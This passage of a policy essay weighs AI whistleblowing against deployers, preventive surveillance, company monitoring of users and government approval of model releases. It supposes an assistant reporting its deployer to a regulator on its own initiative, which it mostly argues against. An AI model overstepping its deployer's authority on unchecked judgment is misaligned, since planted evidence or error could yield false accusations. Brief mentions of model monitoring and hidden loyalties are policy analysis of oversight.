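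Now suppose the assistant tells a regulator that the company is falsifying patients' records. This also goes against the company's wishes, but it may make the patients safer. A deployer's intentions help to identify where a harm came from, but they are a poor guide to what a system should do when the deployer is the wrongdoer.

There are still good reasons to stop models from reporting people on their own initiative. An assistant often sees only part of a situation, and somebody could plant evidence for it to find. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 could not sensibly judge whether its victim was real. With more than a billion people using AI, even a very low error rate would produce many false accusations.

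The published policies mostly follow this reasoning. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may object, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone authorised to do so has given it. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from acting as enforcers of law or morality and gives whistleblowing as an example.

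These rules reduce the risk of a false accusation, but they favour the deployer. Maya's employer can authorise reports about her, but not the reverse. A legislature could require care companies to let their assistants report threats to patients' safety to the regulator. That would protect patients, but it would also place a system that reports to the government in every care home's email.

### Watching everyone to stop a few

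The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for preventive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. If anyone could make one in a kitchen, somebody among billions of people would, and police who act after a crime would be too late.

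Bostrom's most extreme remedy is a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would screen the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. He does not recommend building it now, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant, but he claims that a vulnerable world might need something like it to survive.

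The economist Bryan Caplan described the main danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian regimes weakened when new leaders lost faith in the system and when people could see that life was better elsewhere. Surveillance could identify doubters early, and a world government would leave no other country to compare with. Suppose universal surveillance cut the risk of a catastrophe this century from 10% to 5% but added a 6% risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the system would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason for caution about any measure that would be hard to undo.

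AI companies already do something much milder. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers read conversations when it detects users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It also asks some organisations for a government ID before they can use its most advanced models. A company has good reason to act when it notices a planned attack, but monitoring and identity checks could also discourage people from asking lawful questions, such as those about an illness or an employer's crimes.

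The most powerful users are not always the most closely monitored. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitoring software on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Agencies have a legitimate need to keep classified work secret, but that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice abuse.

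### Who may release a model

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI models. It called for a "voluntary framework" for the government to review them and created no compulsory licensing, according to Just Security. Within days the administration had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Lawfare reported that Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. A company can exclude foreigners only if it knows every user's nationality, so a ban like this creates pressure for identity checks.

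Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved organisations. It had not planned to restrict them and did so at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the best way to work towards wider access but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

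The administration's reason was security, since a model that finds software flaws quickly can help attackers as well as defenders. AISI's test a month later showed that this worry was reasonable. But Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Some secrecy is justified because details of a model's hacking abilities could help criminals, but that doesn't explain why the criteria for approval, or a way to contest a refusal, should be secret.

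A government that decides which models can go on sale also gains leverage over the companies that make them. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions and restrict speech. In June, the administration that had punished Anthropic in February for refusing to allow mass surveillance was deciding whether people could use the company's newest models. None of the critics cited here documents a trade of approval for obedience, but a developer awaiting a decision would know that one was possible without being told.

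Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop the administration from requiring approval without a law authorizing it. But OpenAI complied with a request, and a court has very little to strike down when a company does that.

### Making the conflict smaller

Developers can keep refusals narrow and publish them in advance. A general can plan around two known limits more easily than around a model that might object to anything. This partly answers Thayer's complaint about uncertainty, but "mass surveillance" still needs a definition. Searching one suspect's records is not mass surveillance and searching everyone's is, but the contract also has to specify whether searching the records of 5,000 people who were near a protest counts.

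Companies can also look for misuse without reading everyone's messages. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses AI to group conversations by topic and removes identifying details before analysts see the summaries. In a test on artificial conversations, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, which is enough to notice that a new kind of fraud is spreading. To stop a particular fraudster, somebody still has to connect the pattern to an account, and the user then needs to be protected by a clear rule about who may do so and why.

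Some evidence suggests that audits and rules can restrain people who already have a large database. Under a law known as Section 702, American agencies collect foreigners' communications, which include messages to and from Americans. A court opinion that became public in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches by the FBI, including searches for people arrested at protests and donors to a political campaign. After those searches, the FBI made agents give written reasons and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to government figures, its searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. One large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure, and the remaining searches were not necessarily better justified. Still, the abuses came to light because a court and government auditors could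 inspect secret records.

An appeal is less useful against secret surveillance. Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it, and it had excellent lawyers and a reported valuation of more than $900 billion. But someone whose movements an agency has reconstructed from purchased data usually doesn't know it happened. Agencies could notify people after an investigation ends, or an independent advocate could challenge searches on their behalf while the searches are still secret.

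Davidson and his co-authors put more weight on dividing authority. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to have access to the most capable systems so that no single group gains a decisive advantage. But giving more bodies access also creates more places from which somebody could steal or misuse a dangerous model.

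Governments can divide authority over a model without distributing more copies of it. Launching a nuclear missile, for example, already requires two crew members to act together. In the dispute over Claude, inspectors with security clearance could have examined the department's records and reported to Congress, so that neither Anthropic nor the department alone decided what counted as mass surveillance. The department would have had to accept some delay, Anthropic would have had to accept some decisions it disliked, and the inspectors would have needed enough independence to say no to either.
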